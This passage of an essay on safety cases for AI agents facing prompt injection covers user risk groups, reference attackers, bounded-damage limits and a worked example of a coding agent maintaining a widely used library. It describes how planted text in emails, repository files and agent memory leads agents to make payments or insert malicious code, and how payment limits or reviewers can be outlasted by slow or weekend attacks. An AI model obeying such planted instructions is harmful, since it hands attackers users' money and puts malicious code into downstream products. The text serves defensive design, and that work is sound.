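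But permissions are a better guide to possible losses than to exposure. Counting the attacks that reach each group requires inspecting what the agents read, and the Frontier Model Forum lists privacy-preserving monitoring as an open problem. Permissions also miss some valuable targets, such as a cryptocurrency holder who has never connected a wallet but keeps its recovery phrase in a note the agent can read. The privacy objection applies both to counting attacks and to identifying these users.

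Separate limits could also leave ordinary users with weaker protection. A developer that has met a strict limit for finance staff might neglect everyone else, or charge extra for the best safeguards. Microsoft already includes its email filter for prompt injection only in certain subscriptions.

To prevent this, the developer can set a minimum standard for every user and add further limits for high-risk groups. A limit on total harm would also stop the developer from ignoring many small losses. Companies have their own reason to protect ordinary staff, because an attacker can reach the finance director through an intern's agent. A safety claim about the director must also cover attacks that come through her colleagues' agents.

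This reason doesn't apply to people who use a personal account at home. For them, the objection still holds unless the developer commits to a minimum standard.

### A reference user and a persistent attacker

A developer can describe one demanding case and argue that other users are safer, instead of measuring every group. The description has to cover both the user and the attacker. The user might be a financial controller who can approve payments of up to $100,000 and whose agent reads all her email. The attacker might be a team of three skilled people with six months and $100,000 to spend, who know her suppliers but have no access to her company's systems.

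Clymer and colleagues set useful conditions for the people who play the attacker. These testers should be more skilled than the attackers they represent, earn large sums for succeeding and have no other stake in the result, such as shares in the company. The developer shouldn't train its safeguards on their attacks, except through the routine fixes it also makes for real users. Otherwise, the safeguards may work only against these testers.

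But the attacker should be stronger than the one in their example, a novice with less than $30,000. An attack with a 10% chance of emptying a $500,000 wallet is worth up to $50,000 to a thief. The testers should also be able to practise on a copy of the agent and research the user, as a real attacker would.

The claim fails if some other user is easier to attack. A software developer's agent reads different text and has different tools from a financial controller's agent, so a result for the controller doesn't cover the developer. The safety case therefore needs a reference user for each main kind of access. An organisation can also invalidate the result by changing the agent's settings, for example by letting it pay new suppliers without approval.

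If a safety case assumes an extreme enough attacker, no claim about the model can be proven. Bhattarai and Vu argue that some planted text always has a chance of deceiving the model, so no series of tests can show that an attacker with unlimited time would fail. Clymer and colleagues warn about a milder version of this problem, in which overly cautious assumptions "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly.

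The developer can reply by limiting the attacker its claim covers, as in the description above, just as radiation assessors leave out people with extreme habits. It can also state its confidence in the claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that developers often can't make top-level claims unequivocally, and looks for ways to attach a level of confidence to them.

These changes give the developer a claim it can test, but the claim no longer covers attackers such as government hackers, and the objection still holds for them. The developer should tell users that the claim excludes these attackers, since a journalist or defence contractor may have to plan for them.

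### Assuming that the injection succeeds

A developer can also ask how much damage a compromised model could do, rather than how often the model resists, as David C and Anthropic both recommend.

OpenAI compares an agent to an employee who handles customer complaints and can give refunds. Some customers will lie, and the employee will sometimes believe them. The employer therefore uses software to limit how much the employee can refund each customer, so a successful lie costs the employer only a modest amount.

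The evidence for bounded damage comes from testing the limits on the agent's actions instead of testing the model. Testers can replace the model with a program that requests every harmful action they can think of, and check which requests the surrounding software allows. They don't need to know the attack success rate or which users are high-risk. An argument from bounded damage therefore avoids much of the privacy problem, and it can hold even if the attacker is certain to deceive the model.

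The developer still has to choose the right limits. *ToolFence* (2026) deals with attacks in which the agent uses a permitted tool but the attacker chooses the details, such as the account number for a payment. A list of permitted tools doesn't stop these attacks. As Anthropic notes, an agent that makes payments may not need to pay arbitrary recipients, so the software can restrict the recipients too.

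A limit can also allow a larger loss than it appears to. Suppose the software lets an agent pay out up to $20,000 a day and an employee checks the payments every working morning. An attacker who starts on Friday afternoon could take $60,000 before the check on Monday.

The harm from slow attacks is harder to bound. *ToolFence* identifies attacks spread over many steps as the main remaining danger. Anthropic describes how an agent may save planted text in its memory and act on it much later, when filters no longer check it. An attacker who stays within the daily limit could take money for weeks if nobody notices. The safety case therefore also needs a limit for longer periods, or evidence that someone will notice the attack quickly.

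For the most attractive targets, the bound on losses may be too high to be reassuring. A finance director who pays invoices of $88,000 needs a limit above that amount. Suppose the limit is $100,000 per attack, and she faces ten attacks a year that each have a 1% chance of success. Her company's expected loss could still reach $10,000 a year, so the chance of success still matters. A payment limit also doesn't reduce the harm from stolen documents.

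These strategies work better together. Bounded damage is the best starting point because it depends least on what attackers will do. The developer can then use a reference user to test the dangerous actions the agent must still be able to take. Grouping accounts by permission shows which reference users are needed. Exclusion is suitable for any use that software can reliably block.

### A coding agent for a widely used repository

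Consider an invented example. A volunteer maintains a free software library that thousands of companies build into their products. Her coding agent reads bug reports and proposed changes from strangers, writes code and runs tests. Most of the possible victims are people who use those products and have never heard of her or the agent, so the top claim concerns them:

*In any year, the chance that a prompt injection against the maintainer's agent puts malicious code into a published version of the library is below 1 in 1,000.*

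| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot publish code or reach any key that would let it do so. | Testers control the agent and try to publish something; an auditor checks where the keys are. | An automated system gives the agent's code access to the keys. |
| The agent seldom writes malicious code for an attacker. | Skilled testers attack a copy of the repository, using bug reports that suit it. | An attacker finds a trick the testers missed. |
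| A human reviewer rejects the malicious code that the agent does write. | Testers hide harmless imitations of malicious changes among the agent's normal work and count how many the reviewer approves. | The reviewer gets tired and approves changes out of habit. |

The claim about publishing comes first because without it, a deceived agent could bypass the reviewer. The maintainer can support this claim with a design from Bhattarai and Vu. The agent submits a request in a fixed format, ordinary software checks the request against a set of rules, and a separate program carries it out. The rules would let the agent propose a change but never publish one.

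A sandbox around the agent isn't enough on its own. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) explains that many projects have an automated pipeline that tests, builds and releases code, often with more powerful credentials than the agent has. An agent that can start the pipeline gains indirect use of those credentials. In Goel's small experiment, an agent running on GPT-5.1 followed instructions planted in repository files in nine of ten runs. In another scenario, pipeline scripts leaked secrets in all ten runs. The tests were deliberately simple and had no safeguards, but they show why the auditor has to check the pipeline too.

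How often the agent writes malicious code varies widely between tests. In Anthropic's coding test, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded without safeguards. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites another study in which attacks on coding agents, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, succeeded 50% to 80% of the time. Fifty attacks a year would produce an expected 0.28 malicious changes at the 0.56% rate and 25 at the 50% rate. The maintainer can't be very confident that either rate applies to her case, so the testers need a copy of her repository.

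Even with the lower figure, the reviewer is the weakest part of the safety case. The yearly chance stays below 1 in 1,000 only if the reviewer approves at most about 1 in 280 of the malicious changes. Showing this with 95% confidence would require the reviewer to reject all of about 840 simulated malicious changes, which is more than most reviewers would tolerate.

A second reviewer would help. Testers could show that a reviewer misses no more than 1 in 20 malicious changes if the reviewer catches all of about 60 imitations. If two reviewers each miss 1 in 20 and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1 in 400. But a change that looks innocent to one reviewer will often look innocent to the other, so the real figure would be worse than 1 in 400. A better second check would work differently from the first. For example, software could hold back any change that adds a network connection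 or a new outside package until someone has investigated it.

The maintainer also has to allow for doubt about the claims themselves. Goemans and colleagues suggest giving each claim a probability and carrying these probabilities through the argument. If she is 95% sure of each of the three supporting claims and her doubts are independent, she can be only about 86% sure that all of them are true.

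The safety case must be revised whenever a change lets the agent's code reach the public without human review. For example, the maintainer might allow the agent to merge small corrections automatically while she is on holiday. The claim about the reviewer would then no longer apply to those changes, and an attacker could disguise malicious code as a small correction. She should suspend automatic merging until a new argument covers it. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) recommends that safety arguments for agents track such transfers of authority and the events that invalidate earlier evidence.

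Other events require a narrower review. If the AI company updates the model, the testers have to repeat their attacks. Lee and colleagues point out that such updates may happen without notice and that the people who rely on the model may not control them. If a large bank starts using the library, a successful attack becomes far more valuable even though the software stays the same, so the testers should assume a richer and more patient attacker.

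The maintainer will know if she changes the agent's permissions, but she may never learn that a bank has adopted her library. The safety case should therefore set a date for the next review even if nothing seems to have changed.
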